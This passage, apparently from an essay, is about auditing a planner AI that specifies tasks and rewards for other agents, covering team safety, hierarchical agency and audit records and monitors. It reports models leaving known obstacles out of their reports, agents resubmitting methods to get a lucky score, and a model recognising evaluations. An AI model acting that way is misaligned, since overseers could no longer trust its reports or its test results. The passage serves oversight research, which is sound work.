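The planner's own account of its work may not help. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both newer models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

### When agents leave safety to each other

Agents that each behave well alone may not behave well as a team. Srinivasan and colleagues, in *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), studied why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. They found that agents in teams often left responsibility to others. These agents checked less and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on.

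Suppose a single agent checks for a hazard 90% of the time. In a team of five, each agent expects the others to check, so it checks only 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of them checks is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, so the team is more likely than the single agent to miss the hazard.

Group chats and having agents criticise each other's work didn't reliably improve safety. Safety improved when one agent was in charge of it, or when a coordinator published a safety specification for the team. The coordinator is much like a planner, except that its specification instructs agents instead of training them. This is evidence that a planner can make a team safer by stating clearly what its agents have to check. But the agents may then ignore whatever the planner leaves out, just as no assistant checks the novel's ending in the recursive reward modelling example.

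### Is it enough to check the planner?

In *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with Claude, Jan Kulveit argues that AI safety needs a mathematical theory of agents made of other agents, such as a company whose departments and employees have their own goals. Kulveit counts a group as an agent when people can usefully predict its behaviour from its beliefs and goals, as they often can with a company but not with a crowd in a shopping mall.

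The theory, which doesn't exist yet, would use the same kind of mathematical object for the whole and its parts. Kulveit thinks modelling agents who vote to produce a contract isn't good enough, because the contract has to be treated differently from the agents. The theory should also be able to describe conflicts between levels, or a company that wants more loyal employees. Kulveit hopes for something like game theory, which gave people a precise way to analyse cooperation and conflict they had understood only informally.

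A reader suggested that the key question is still whether the agents at the top of the hierarchy are aligned. Kulveit replied that "higher level" here means the whole group, which may have less power than its parts. For instance, a university's Tea Appreciation Society has only a little ability to act as a group. The reader also doubted that treating the parts of a mind as agents is useful, and worried that AI safety researchers rely too heavily on mathematics.

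In a two-level system, the planner's alignment matters a great deal, because a planner with bad goals can misuse subordinates that work perfectly. But a planner with good goals doesn't guarantee that the whole system behaves well. In the room with two doors, the robot takes the longer route even if the planner wants the shorter one, and Srinivasan and colleagues found safety problems that came from how agents behave in teams. Until there is a theory that predicts such effects, people have to test the whole system as well as the planner.

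### An audit of the planner

An audit starts with records that the planner can't change. The training program should save them directly, without relying on the planner's summaries. They should include:

- every specification, including rejected drafts, and the version of the planner that wrote it;
- the measure of success, with proof that the planner chose it before training;
- every training run and score, including repeats of the same method;
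- the recordings and action logs behind each report;
- every permission that a subordinate receives, and who approved it;
- every subtask that the planner abandons, with its reason.

Chen and colleagues' system shows how to enforce some of this. Before training, each agent has to describe its method and the reasons for it in a short paper, which the system then locks. One monitor checks the code for forbidden data, and another checks that it matches the paper. Any edit to approved code requires a new review. A full list of runs also reveals when an agent has submitted the same method repeatedly to get a lucky score.

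A single Eureka search can produce 80 reward functions, so people can't read everything a planner writes. Reviewers should start with specifications where a mistake would be hardest to undo, those that give a subordinate new permissions, and those that many agents will use. They should also read any measure of success the planner wrote and any subtask it made easier after a failure. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, points out that even if AI takes over all research that has an easily checked numerical score, people still have to decide which scores are worth maximising.

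Reading a random sample of the remaining specifications helps reviewers find common mistakes they didn't expect, but it often misses rare ones. If 5% of a large set share a flaw that reviewers would recognise, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% have the flaw, the chance falls to about 45%.

The planner shouldn't be able to see the final test of the whole task. Chen and colleagues used the computer's operating system to block the agents' access to their hidden benchmark. They then used that benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so it was no longer an independent test of the chosen method. Their independent test was a separate audit in which an AI system held longer conversations with the trained model. Anyone checking a planner should likewise keep one test that nobody uses to choose anything, and should retrain agents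 on the final reward several times to see whether the result was luck.

Auditors can test the planner's judgment by giving it reports with known faults. One report might combine a perfect success score with a recording of a robot leaning on a box it was supposed to push with its hands. The auditors then count how often the planner notices the problem and how often it changes the reward. They should mix these reports with ordinary work, because a planner that recognises a test may behave differently. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. If the planner often misses one kind of fault, people should check recordings for that fault themselves until the planner improves.
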